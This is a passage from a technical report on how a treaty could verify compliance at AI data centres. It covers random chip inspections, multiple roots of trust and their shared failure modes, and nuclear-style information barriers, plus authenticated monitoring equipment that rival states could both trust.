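4. They combine the numbers bit by bit, $R = r_1 \oplus r_2$, where each bit of $R$ is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. A public program then uses $R$ to select chips from the list.

If either number is random, so is $R$. Neither side can adjust its number after seeing the other's, because its hash would no longer match. Including the sender's name stops one side from copying the other's commitment. The numbers should have at least 128 bits, since anyone could find a short one by hashing every possibility.

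Whoever reveals second can work out which chips will be inspected before revealing, and can then refuse to reveal. If 1% of the chips are altered, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of missing all of them, so a prover that could abandon unfavorable draws without penalty would get a sample with no altered chips after about 20 attempts on average. The treaty should therefore treat a refusal to reveal as a refusal to admit inspectors.

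### Warning time

If removing the traces of an attack takes an hour per chip, ten technicians can clean up 100 chips in ten hours. A day's notice would then make the inspection useless, even if nobody knows in advance which chips will be drawn. The return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose have this weakness, because the prover has up to two days to clean up the requested chip. A chip that arrives on time was probably in the right country, but it may have come from an undeclared hall.

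The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets it carry out some routine inspections without advance notice. At some nuclear fuel plants, operators also send regular declarations to an electronic "mailbox" before they know whether inspectors will come, so they can't adjust their figures to suit a visit. The daily commitments that protect a chip's past records would serve the same purpose in a data centre.

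At large sites, the verifier could station inspectors permanently and reveal the random numbers only once the inspectors are in the hall. At smaller sites, cameras at the doors and in the aisles could record from the notice until the inspectors arrive. A prover could still reverse a change in software within seconds, without anyone approaching the machine.

### Chips missing from the declaration

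Sampling chips from the registry can't reveal unregistered ones. Inspectors can catch undeclared chips inside a declared hall by also picking rack positions at random and checking that any chips there are registered. Neither kind of sampling can detect a secret hall elsewhere, and a hall for 100 chips can be small.

Avellar and Grunewald recount that the IAEA's early safeguards relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities, and that the agency failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. After that failure, it began to draw on a much broader range of information about each state.

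For chips, the most promising extra source is the factory. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make advanced chips in 2023. Monitors could record each chip there and follow it to its first owner. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would have to account for it. This works less well for the many chips sold before monitoring began, and their number sets a lower limit on the size of secret run the system can detect.

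### Attacks that leave no trace

Shavit assumed that most hardware attacks leave damage an inspector would later notice. Traceless attacks such as DDRop have since weakened that assumption. The formula also assumes that inspectors' chances of noticing each altered chip are independent. If a well-rehearsed method of altering chips always passes the usual examination, $q$ is zero and more inspections don't make detection more likely.

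If the traces are too small to see on site, the verifier can send part of its sample to a laboratory. Thoroughly examining 15 of the 300 chips would give a 14% chance of finding one of the altered chips, and examining 23 would give about 20%.

If no trace remains, inspectors have to catch the equipment in place, and their chance of doing so depends on how long the prover needs it. Equipment that stays attached for a tenth of the time gives $q = 0.1$ at best, and 300 surprise inspections have a 26% chance of catching it. If the prover needs only one hour with each chip to copy its key, the chance of catching the equipment over 116 days is about 0.1%.

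After that hour, the only thing wrong is that the key has been stolen. An inspector can disconnect the chip and check whether reports in its name keep arriving. If they do, that proves someone has copied the key. But the prover's escorts can see which chip the inspector has disconnected, so they can avoid detection by stopping the forged reports in time.

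## Several roots of trust of different design

A prover with a copied key can forge a chip's reports only because the verifier relies on a single secret per chip. If the verifier accepted a report only when two or three separately made components in the same server had signed it, the prover would have to break several of them for every chip it wanted to hide.

If each chip in the centre carries only one of several designs, a cheating prover can target the chips with the weakest design. If every report instead needs a signature from each design, the prover has to defeat them all to hide even one chip. At the earlier illustrative prices of $10 million to find an attack and $100,000 to repeat it on each chip, hiding 100 chips costs $60 million with three designs and $20 million with one. A rich state could pay either sum, so the larger benefit is the chance that one of the three designs has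 no flaw that the state can exploit in secret.

### Three rules for agreement

Suppose each AI chip in the example centre has three roots of trust, each of which checks the chip's software and signs the hourly report. The treaty must specify what happens when the three roots disagree.

| Rule | Breaks needed to forge a report | Faulty or hostile parts that can block honest use |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 3 | 1 |
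| Two of three must agree | 2 | 2 |
| Any one may raise an alarm | 3 | 1, by raising a false alarm |

If a report needs signatures from $k$ of $n$ roots, then breaking $k$ roots allows a forgery, and $n - k + 1$ faulty or compromised roots can block an honest report. These two thresholds add up to $n + 1$, so with a fixed number of roots, making forgery harder makes obstruction easier. If three of five roots must sign, both thresholds are three.

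Under the alarm rule, each root has to send a regular "all OK" signal, because a prover could otherwise silence a root by cutting its connection. This makes the rule much like requiring all three roots to agree, except that when a signature is missing, the verifier can send an inspector instead of stopping the chip.

Ordinary breakdowns also affect how many signatures to require. If 1% of the roots fail each year and nobody replaces them, a rule requiring all three signatures would stop about 297 honest chips out of 10,000 by the end of the year, because each would have at least one dead root. A two-of-three rule would stop only the roughly three chips with at least two dead roots.

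A treaty could combine the rules. A chip could keep running as long as two of its three roots sign, while any missing or conflicting signature would trigger an inspection. The prover would then have to compromise all three roots to cheat unnoticed, and a saboteur would have to make two fail to stop a chip. This would add about 300 inspections a year to the 940 that random sampling requires, an increase of about a third.

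### The guarantee processor

FlexHEG's guarantee processor is much simpler than the AI chip it checks, so outsiders can audit it more easily. Petrie and colleagues place it between the AI chip and the rest of the world:

1. It reads the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip, and some of the chip's internal state.
2. It checks them against an agreed rule, such as a limit on the total computation used to train a model.
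3. It signs a certificate that the chip has kept the rule, without revealing the model or the data.
4. If its owners or a treaty have set it up to do so, it blocks work that would break the rule.

Petrie and Aarne add that the processor needs a reliable clock, a secure source of random numbers and a way to accept updates only from authorised parties. They would also like it to be fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. Rechecking one unit takes about 0.5% of the chip's computing power.

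Adding a root of trust of a different design might not require a new AI chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the network card, which handles traffic between servers and can come from a different manufacturer than the AI chip. Amazon already uses its own network cards in its Nvidia NVL72 racks.

The verifier still has to trust whoever made the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest that one way to address this is to buy processors from several makers, run the same instructions on all of them and compare the outputs. Makers of safety-critical electronics use a similar technique, called lockstep, to catch hardware faults. If two processors disagree, the verifier knows something is wrong but not which one is at fault, so a third is needed to settle it by vote. Petrie and Aarne warn that using several processors may make it easier for a single compromised one to sabotage the AI chip's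 use, which is the obstruction problem from the table.

Lockstep catches a processor that gives a wrong answer, but not one that leaks a secret while giving the right answer. If all three processors hold the same signing key, a backdoor in any one of them is enough to steal it. The processors also run the same program on the same data, so an error in the program or false data produces three matching wrong answers.

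### Myst, a signing device made from untrusted chips

The danger of a shared signing key goes away if no chip ever holds the whole key. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, built a device called Myst on this principle. It is a circuit board with 120 smartcard chips in 40 groups of three, and the three chips in each group come from different manufacturers. A group creates a key and signs with it as follows:

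1. Each chip $i$ picks a random secret $x_i$ and computes a public value from it.
2. The chips exchange commitments to their public values, and reveal the values only after all the commitments have arrived. This stops a backdoored chip from choosing its value to steer the group towards a key that an attacker knows.
3. The public values add up to the group's public key. The matching private key is $x = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, but no chip ever computes this sum.
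4. To sign a message, each chip produces a partial signature, and a host computer adds the three together:

$$\sigma = \sum_i (r_i - x_i e) = r - x e.$$

Here $r_i$ is a number that chip $i$ uses only once, $r$ is the sum of these numbers, and $e$ is a hash that depends on the message. Anyone can check the result against the group's single public key. An attacker who controls two chips still lacks the third share. Even if attackers have compromised all three chips, they cannot forge a signature unless they pool their shares, which they might not do if the chips come from three rival states.

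The extra security added little delay. Signing took about 517 milliseconds whether one chip or ten took part, because the chips work simultaneously. This excludes a preparatory step of about 169 milliseconds, which the team ran in advance. Decryption slowed by less than 0.8%. Creating a key took 303 milliseconds longer with three chips than with one, but a device rarely needs to create one. The whole board produced 77 signatures a second, while hourly reports from the example centre would require fewer than three a second.

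Myst protects the key, but it doesn't establish that the signed statement is true. Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge that malicious software on an authorised host computer could make the chips sign anything. Under a treaty, the host would belong to the prover, so each root would have to check evidence from the AI chip itself before contributing its part of the signature, as a guarantee processor could.

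The device also depends on an honest operator to load the software and choose chips from different manufacturers. All 40 groups contain chips from the same three manufacturers, so a manufacturer that had hidden an off-switch in its chips could stop every group at once.

### The arithmetic of shared risk

Mavroudis and colleagues estimate the probability that a group of $k$ chips is secure as $1 - q^k$, where $q$ is the probability that any one chip is compromised. If $q = 0.1$ and $k = 3$, the probability that all three chips are compromised is $0.1^3 = 0.001$. The formula holds only if the chips are compromised independently of one another.

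Now suppose that a fifth of each root's risk comes from a cause that would break all the roots together, a common-mode failure. If $\beta$ is the shared fraction, the probability that all $n$ roots fall is roughly

$$P \approx \beta q + \big((1 - \beta)\,q\big)^n.$$

With $\beta = 0.2$ and three roots, this gives $0.02 + 0.08^3$, or about 0.02, which is 20 times the figure for independent roots.

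| Arrangement | Chance of forgery if risks are independent | Chance if a fifth of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| One root | 10% | 10% |
| Two roots, both must agree | 1% | 2.6% |
| Three roots, two must agree | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Three roots, all must agree | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Five roots, all must agree | 0.001% | 2.0% |

When the roots share some of the risk, a fourth or fifth root adds almost no protection. Reducing the shared fraction from a fifth to a twentieth would help far more, lowering the figure for three roots to 0.6%.

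A 10% chance is also optimistic for the enclaves now on sale. If a state had a 90% chance of breaking each of three roots, it would break all three 73% of the time even if the risks were independent. Several roots help only if at least one of them is hard to break. A state will also look for a shared flaw first, because finding one means it doesn't have to find two more.

### Programs that fail together

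Software engineers have measured how often separately made systems fail together. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the 1970s, several teams write the same program, and a vote among the versions is supposed to hide any one team's mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

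Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each student worked alone from the same specification. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Each program was very reliable, and six never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed together. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers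 in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Programs from different universities also shared faults.

Avizienis and several of his former students criticized the experiment, arguing that it measured casual classroom programming on a small problem, with too little testing, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, six programs contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

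In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can make two programs fail on the same case, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. They also thought the critics' 64-page specification dictated so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. Meanwhile, a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, had tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. The group's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, notes that duplicate hardware works well against physical wear because parts wear out independently, but that this doesn't automatically carry over to design mistakes.

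The critics had a point about scale, and Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other programs. But it held up when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents from five vendors. Shape of Code reports 424 joint failures among the programs written in Rust, where six would be expected if the programs failed independently. Using a different vendor's AI to write the firmware for each root would therefore not guarantee that the roots fail independently.

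Voting did make the 1986 programs more reliable. Groups of three failed in 0.004% of cases on average, compared with 0.07% for a single program. That is about 17 times better, but the improvement would have been several hundredfold if the programs had failed independently. Treaty designers should expect several roots of trust to improve reliability too, but by much less than the formula for independent failures predicts. The gain may be smaller still, because the experiment used random cases, whereas a state would search for the cases in which every root fails.

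A treaty body also cannot establish through testing that different roots of trust fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence where the required failure rates are extremely low. The body would have to examine the designs for shared causes of failure instead.

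### Intel, AMD and Nvidia

The enclave breaks of 2025 showed that hardware roots of trust from different companies can fail together. Intel and AMD compete and design their own processors, but the same attack worked on both companies' server enclaves because they shared a weakness in memory encryption. Chuang and colleagues describe this kind of encryption as a step back from Intel's earlier enclaves, taken to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Companies that sell to the same customers face the same demands, so they may make the same trade-off independently.

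Nvidia's attestation relied on the CPU's, so it failed too, even without needing to share the flaw. A server with an Intel CPU and an Nvidia AI chip appears to have two roots of trust from two companies. If both had to agree, a forgery should have taken two breaks, but it took one. Designers should count only the roots that would still work if all the others were compromised.

Requiring attestations from both Intel and AMD would have stayed secure a little longer, because TEE.fail extracted attestation keys only from Intel's machines. About six months later, a prover that delayed installing AMD's update could have used Fabricked to forge AMD's reports as well.

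### What real separation requires

Different brand names are weak evidence that two roots are independent. The table lists what they should not have in common.

| Shared element | What could break every root at once |
|---|---|
| Designers | A reused circuit block, or a mistake that engineers with similar training tend to make |
| Foundry | A secret change at the factory |
| Design tools | A faulty or sabotaged program that puts the same flaw in every chip |
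| Cryptography | A weakness in one algorithm, or in the code that implements it |
| Jurisdiction | A government that puts pressure on several companies |
| Evidence | A false data feed that every root relies on |

Myst's chips came from different manufacturers, but they all used the same signature method and ran versions of the same application. An error in that application could have defeated all three chips in a group.

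Finding different foundries is easier for roots of trust than for AI chips, because a small security chip doesn't need the most advanced factory. Mavroudis and colleagues name NXP, STMicroelectronics, Samsung, Infineon and Athena as smartcard makers with their own foundries.

Roots of trust are harder to diversify by jurisdiction, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. Adding a root from another country protects the verifier against pressure from one government, but it could also let another government obstruct honest use. If three roots from different countries must all agree, any one of those governments could order its manufacturer to stop the data centre. Under a two-of-three rule, two governments would have to act together to do this.

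Knight and Leveson doubted that chance alone would produce enough variety. They pointed out that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them. A treaty body could do the same by assigning each team a different algorithm and different tools, then having reviewers look for overlaps in the finished designs. The teams would still need a shared statement of what the roots must check, and an ambiguity in it could mislead all of them.

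### Open designs

Anyone can study an open chip design for flaws, including a rival state's engineers. Each state can also have the chip made in a factory it trusts, which would reduce the risk from a single foundry or government. Gloria Z names three projects that publish security chip designs, OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, and notes that some open designs have been used in commercial products such as Chromebooks.

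Even if a chip's design is open, the finished chip may not match it. Gloria Z considers manufacturing and supply chains still quite opaque. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing scans of randomly selected chips with the published plans, or using reconfigurable chips (FPGAs). An FPGA's regular structure may be easier to inspect. Its owner can also arrange the same logic in many different ways, so someone who planted a backdoor at the factory couldn't know where the important parts would end up.

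If every party adopted the same open design, however, one flaw could defeat all the roots. If, for example, public scrutiny lowered the chance of a usable flaw from 10% to 3%, there would still be a 3% chance of a flaw that could defeat every root.

| Roots that must all agree | Chance that all fall |
|---|---|
| One closed design | 10% |
| Three copies of one open design | 3% |
| Three closed designs with a fifth of their risk shared | 2.1% |
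| One open and one unrelated closed design | 0.3% |

Three copies of the open design are better than a single closed design, but slightly worse than three closed designs that are only partly independent. Pairing the open design with one unrelated design is much better than either set of three, though it uses only two roots. The 0.3% figure for this pair assumes full independence. If the two designs shared even a 1% risk, it would exceed 1%.

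Open designs are therefore valuable as one root among several, but a treaty should not make any of them the standard for all. Two different open designs would be even better, if they didn't reuse the same circuit blocks or cryptographic code. Reviewers could find such overlap more easily in open designs because they could compare the plans directly, whereas with closed designs they would have to rely on the manufacturers' claims.

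## Verification equipment that two rivals can both trust

No matter how many roots of trust a server contains, someone has to install equipment to collect and check their evidence. In a data centre, this equipment sits close to the prover's models and customer data, so the prover will suspect the verifier of using it to spy. The verifier will also suspect the prover of rigging it.

In nuclear arms control, authentication is the process by which the verifier gains confidence that monitoring equipment reports truthfully. Certification is the process by which the prover gains confidence that the equipment is safe to use and leaks no secrets. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* reduces both to the same test: the equipment must do everything the parties have agreed and nothing else. The second requirement is the hard one, because it means proving that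 other functions are absent.

Each side also wants to be the last to handle the equipment, since anyone left alone with it could alter it. Brotz treats a device as supplied by whichever side last had sole control of it, even if it came from an ordinary shop. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, the prover had most control. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that a verifier that supplied its own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The prover could spend eight hours partly dismantling it with an inspector present, and stored it between inspections. This was tolerable because the equipment only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. A device that reads an AI developer's network traffic is more complicated and handles many more secrets.

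### The Los Alamos procedure

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes a way for both sides to inspect the equipment privately. The prover examines the device that the inspectors will use, and the verifier examines an identical copy. The table also shows what would happen to each safeguard if every copy had the same flaw.

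| Step | What it protects against | If every copy has the same flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Both sides develop the system together and keep identical reference copies | Parts that one side doesn't understand | This is the best chance to find the flaw; if both teams miss it, the reference copies have it too |
| 2. The prover certifies several finished copies | Copies that store or transmit secrets | The prover may find a leak, but has no reason to report a flaw that helps it cheat |
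| 3. The verifier picks one copy at random for use and at least one for its laboratory; both sides seal the rest as spares | Tampering during certification, and doctored replacements | Every copy the verifier could pick is flawed, and so are the spares |
| 4. The verifier examines its copies in the laboratory | Departures from the agreed design | The copies match the design, so only a fresh review of the design would help |
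| 5. Both sides test the chosen copy on site | Breakdowns and plainly wrong results | The test finds the flaw only if it affects the test results |
| 6. Both sides use the chosen copy in the inspection | Nothing further | The inspection may give a false result or leak secrets |

Random selection works well against a prover that alters only some copies. Suppose there are ten copies, and the verifier randomly takes one for use and three for its laboratory. If the prover has altered one copy, the verifier has a 10% chance of using it and a 30% chance of sending it to the laboratory. Altering two copies raises the prover's chance of cheating undetected to 13% and its chance of getting caught to 53%. These figures assume that the laboratory recognises any altered copy. To reduce the 10% chance that a single altered copy is used, the parties would have to build more copies, because examining more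 of the unused ones wouldn't change it.

The same idea can protect the prover when the verifier supplies the equipment. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, describe a scheme in which the verifier delivers $n$ copies, the prover takes apart all but two, and the inspectors use those two interchangeably. They put the chance of missing a malicious substitution at

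$$p = \frac{2}{n(n-1)},$$

or about 2.2% for ten copies. This is the chance that two altered copies both survive. If a single altered copy is enough to leak a secret, its chance of surviving is $2/n$, or 20%, so a prover worried about leaks would need many more copies than the formula suggests.

Testing is weak protection against a deliberate flaw. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warns that performance tests will not reveal a "hidden switch", a feature that makes equipment behave correctly during tests and give false results in use. Tolk recommends buying parts anonymously where possible, so that an adversary can't tamper with the items inspectors will receive. Anonymous buying doesn't help if the manufacturer has put the same flaw in every chip it sells.

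Tolk also notes that random selection can't be used once a device has measured something sensitive. The prover can't let the device leave, so the verifier never gets to take apart the one copy whose result it relied on. The verifier also has to keep track of that copy inside the prover's building from selection until the inspection. MacArthur and colleagues concede that random selection can be cumbersome and expensive. Their procedure also assumes that both sides are committed to the treaty.

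Verification equipment should be easier to test on site in a data centre than in a warhead inspection. Testing a warhead detector properly requires kilograms of weapons material that belongs to the prover, who would know which sample was in the machine. To test AI equipment, the verifier could prepare thousands of computations in secret and feed in a few at random.

### Thirty years of information barriers

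Since the late 1980s, weapons laboratories have been trying to build an information barrier, a system that measures a secret object and displays only a simple result such as pass or fail. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and Finney, 2012) reproduces a design from 2000 that sends the result to the display through an optical fibre or some other one-way path. A "security watchdog" reacts if someone opens the enclosure.

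Designers of nuclear verification equipment praised simplicity but rarely achieved it. Kütt and Glaser (2019) report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that one American system used five computers and that its successor collected data with Windows XP. They conclude that after thirty years no single system had satisfied both the prover, who must be willing to let the device measure classified objects, and the inspector, who must have high confidence in the result. They blame a lack of trust in the electronics.

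There is no accepted method for proving that an electronic system is free of vulnerabilities. Kowitt and colleagues say, citing a 2015 review of warhead verification by Jie Yan and Alexander Glaser, that current inspection techniques can't confirm the absence of undeclared logic among the millions of transistors in a modern chip. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), a report by American government experts, had already warned that confidence in a monitoring system can approach 100% but never reach it, and that each further gain costs more. It advised designers to consider an older processor, even if it was slower, because it would have fewer unnecessary features to check.

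Brotz suggests building confidence during development instead of trying to inspect only the finished device. For a circuit board, reviewers would compare:

1. the circuit diagram with the agreed requirements;
2. the list of electrical connections with the diagram;
3. the layout of the board with the list of connections;
4. the finished board with the layout.

Once reviewers accept one stage, it becomes the reference for the next. They then only have to check that later copies exactly match the approved version, which for software can be as simple as comparing hashes. The first comparison at each stage is harder because reviewers have to judge whether two different kinds of description are functionally equivalent. Brotz says that many of the tools for this don't exist or are still at the research stage. Even with perfect tools, the last comparison is much easier for a board than for the inside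 of a modern chip.

### Old processors and loose components

Kütt and Glaser took the advice about older processors much further. They built an information barrier around an Apple IIe home computer and its 6502 processor, which was designed in the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in today's processors. Hobbyists have photographed the 6502's circuit and rebuilt it transistor by transistor, so outsiders know it unusually well. Kütt and Glaser also think it implausible that anyone in the 1970s hid a flaw in it to defeat a type of inspection that didn't exist yet.

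The old computer sorted gamma rays from a test source into 12 energy bands and compared the counts with those from a reference object. Each measurement took two to three minutes. The results from 150 measurements of a matching source were clearly distinct from those of 150 measurements of a slightly different one. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) describes keeping the sensitive data on punched cards, so that no electronic memory has to store it permanently.

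However, a 6502 bought today may not be vintage, because a company still makes them. Kütt and Glaser planned to use X-ray microscopes to compare chips with the known circuit, or to confirm the chips' age. Speed is a bigger obstacle for an AI treaty. Their device could record at most about 20,000 events a second, at one byte each, while an Nvidia H100's connection to the wider network can carry millions of times as much data. A vintage processor would therefore be too slow to monitor an AI chip's traffic, though it could compare two hashes.

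Kowitt and colleagues built their barrier without any processors, using about 500 separate components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal from the detector. The device counts neutrons in agreed time windows and displays the total on a row of lights. It distinguished highly enriched from depleted uranium with a confidence of six standard deviations.

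Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a malicious component in the device at the factory or in transit, and they did not work out how to authenticate the detector, cables or power supply. To measure something else, the parties would have to physically alter the circuit. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a method that compares two objects with neutrons, using no electronics for the measurement itself and acquiring no data about either object. A warhead emits radiation that simple equipment can measure, but an AI model exists only as data, so checking a model requires digital processing somewhere.

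### Random tests for hidden switches

Vavrek and colleagues looked for hidden switches by testing equipment under random and sometimes abnormal settings. Programmers have used this technique, called fuzz testing, since the 1980s to find bugs. The team applied it to a complete radiation detector, including its hardware and software:

1. Before handing the detector over, the verifier measures a harmless radioactive source many times, changing the settings at random, and keeps the list of settings secret.
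2. The prover certifies the detector and may tamper with it.
3. After the inspection, the verifier gets the detector back, repeats the same series and compares each new result with the old one.

Because radioactive decay is random, the results never match exactly. The team therefore calculated

$$\frac{\chi^2}{\nu} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{(p_j - p'_j)^2}{p_j + p'_j},$$

where $p_j$ and $p'_j$ are the counts in energy channel $j$ before and after, and $J$ is the number of channels, here 1,024. If only chance separates the two results, the value is close to 1. A value above a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

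The team tried this against two kinds of tampering, with 100 measurements in each series. In one trial, hidden code inflated the counts by 10% during the hour of the inspection, which would hide the removal of some nuclear material. Repeating the series raised 38 alarms, roughly as expected, because about a third of the random clock settings fell within that hour. In the other trial, the code adjusted any total that looked unusual, and 70 measurements raised an alarm. An untampered detector raised no alarms in the first trial and one in the second, possibly because it had just started up.

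These are good results against fairly simple tampering. The team had to set the threshold at 2 for one trial and 4 for the other, probably because the detector's readings drifted between trials. The team ran both trials in the same place within a few hours, whereas a detector in actual use might spend weeks in another country between tests.

Random tests also find a hidden switch only if they trigger it. The odds follow the same formula as for random chip inspections. If a third of the possible settings trigger the switch, 100 tests are practically certain to find it, but if only one setting in 10,000 does, 100 tests will miss it 99% of the time. Vavrek and colleagues concede that tests with their harmless source would miss a switch triggered only by weapons material. Equipment for an AI treaty could contain a switch triggered only by a secret 128-bit code, which no feasible number of random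 tests would find.

### A processor for each side

If no processor can satisfy both sides, each side can supply its own. For nuclear verification, *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) proposed dividing equipment into modules so that one party could supply a module and the other could still trust it. Designers of AI verification can go further by arranging the equipment so that the two sides never have to trust the same processor.

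The only parts both sides then have to trust are optical and contain no logic. A passive splitter divides the light in a fibre so that two receivers get the same signal. A one-way link has a laser at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so data can't travel back.

Suppose the verifier wants hashes of the traffic on one of the prover's network links. (How a verifier would use such hashes is a separate problem.) The prover needs to know that nothing else gets out:

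1. A splitter gives the verifier's device a copy of the traffic. The device computes the hashes and sends them out through a fibre.
2. Another splitter copies this output to the prover's own processor, which computes the same hashes. If the verifier's device has added or changed a single bit, the two won't match.
3. The correct bits could still carry a hidden message in their timing or in slight changes to the light. The output therefore passes through a relay that belongs to the prover. The relay converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and sends the data on in batches or at random times.
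4. The prover could use the relay to alter the hashes, so a further splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the verifier's device, which compares it with what it sent.

To check some of the data behind the hashes, the verifier sends a request through a one-way link into a closed system in the prover's building. Each side has its own processors there, and after their results match, the verifier receives only a short answer in an agreed format.

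### Using a fast chip that nobody trusts

Some of these checks need a lot of computing power. To confirm that a declared model produced a declared output, the verifier has to rerun part of the computation. A processor simple enough to audit thoroughly would be far too slow for this, so the verifier would need an AI chip, which is too complex to trust.

The verifier can divide the work between the simple device and the fast chip. The simple device sends the chip the model and the inputs, but not the output the prover declared. The chip returns its result, and the simple device compares it with the declared output. A compromised chip can't just copy the declared output, because it never receives it.

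This protection fails if the chip can get the answer in some other way. The prover supplies both the inputs and the declared output, so it might hide the answer in the inputs for a rigged chip to read. The verifier can make this harder by repeating some computations on chips from different makers, though those chips may still share flaws.

Both sides' machines must also produce exactly the same result. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The prover would have to record details that affect this order, such as how many requests the chip processed together. Without these records, computations that the prover reported honestly would fail the check.

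Failed checks can also leak information. If the verifier's device is designed to fail at chosen times, the timing of a failure can convey much more than one bit. A year has 8,760 hours, and there are about $2^{128}$ ways to choose 12 of them, so a device that could time a dozen failures to the hour could reveal a 128-bit encryption key. The two sides would need to agree on a maximum number of faults and delay fault reports by random amounts.

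### How the two approaches compare

| | One device that both sides trust | Separate devices that check each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Several copies for each one in use, and a long joint development | Two sets of processors, plus splitters and relays; the target is under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% |
| Speed | The designs that are easiest to inspect are far too slow for AI traffic | Modern processors can keep up with many links; slow checks cover only a random sample |
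| Leakage | A flaw that both sides missed could leak secrets unnoticed | The prover checks every outgoing bit, but deliberate faults can still carry a little information |
| Remaining assumptions | No flaw common to all copies; nobody altered the chosen copy after selection | Each side's own processors are sound; the optical parts hide nothing; nobody tampers with the equipment in the hall |

For an AI treaty, separate devices are the better choice because neither side has to prove that a modern chip contains nothing hidden, which thirty years of nuclear research failed to achieve. The equipment could also be ready sooner, because most of it is already on sale. But no one has built the complete arrangement yet, whereas researchers have built and tested several information barriers.

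The verifier's own processor is still vulnerable to tampering because it sits in the prover's building. Cross-checks let the prover confirm that the processor leaks nothing, but the verifier can't rely on them to detect tampering. A prover that gained control of the processor could make it send false hashes that match those from the prover's own processor. Guards, cameras and random inspections therefore have to protect this device as well as the AI chips.

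The Los Alamos procedure is still useful for the optical parts. Splitters are cheap and have no memory, so the verifier can take them apart in a laboratory even after they have carried secret traffic. It could never do this with an information barrier that had been in use. If the example centre had 40 monitored links with three splitters each, the verifier could replace and examine all 120 every year.

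## Joint custody of verification keys

When each side has its own processor, the prover can recompute almost every bit that leaves the verifier's device. The exception is the device's signature, which requires a secret key that would also let the prover forge reports. Nuclear verification researchers worked for nearly two decades on who should hold such keys.

### Authenticating a sensor on a rival's soil

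Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, studied sensors that would be placed in a host country to check whether it was testing nuclear weapons. The monitor had to know that the readings came from the sensor and that nobody had altered or replayed them. The host wanted to read everything the sensor sent, in case it was being used to spy. Third parties needed evidence they could believe if the two sides disagreed.

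The simplest solution is a secret key that the sensor shares with the monitor. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives the example of a sensor that appends 16 zeros to a 48-bit reading and encrypts the result. The monitor accepts only messages that decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros, so a host that guesses has one chance in 65,536 of passing off a forgery. But the host can't read a message until the monitor hands over that message's key, which has to happen after the transmission because the host could otherwise use the key to forge. Once both sides have the key, either could have written the message, so the message proves nothing to a third party.

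Public-key signatures remove the delay. The sensor signs with a private key, and the host gets the public key in advance. The host can read and check each message before forwarding it, but can't forge one. However, the monitor supplied the sensor and may have kept a copy of the private key. The monitor could then fabricate evidence of a violation, and a guilty host could dismiss genuine evidence as fabricated.

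In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons proposed chaining several authentication systems together, one from each party. Each party has to trust only the part it contributed, and no party has to keep data secret from the others. Forging data undetectably would require all the parties to act together. No party can disown a message by claiming the others forged it, and none can discredit the record by leaking its own key.

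Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the sensor's measurements were trustworthy. The equivalent for an AI treaty is a report that both the verifier's and the prover's modules sign, and it is likewise only as accurate as the data the modules receive.

### Test-ban monitoring stations

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has an International Monitoring System. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Draelos recommended public-key authentication for treaties with many members and advised using it at every critical station. With a shared secret key, every member able to check the data could also forge it, whereas a public key lets any number of members check the data without being able to forge it.

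Draelos also considered where to authenticate the data. A signature protects data only from the moment of signing, so a host could alter readings on their way to a signing computer. In a data centre, the monitoring device should therefore sign its output before the data reaches any of the prover's servers.

### The subliminal channel

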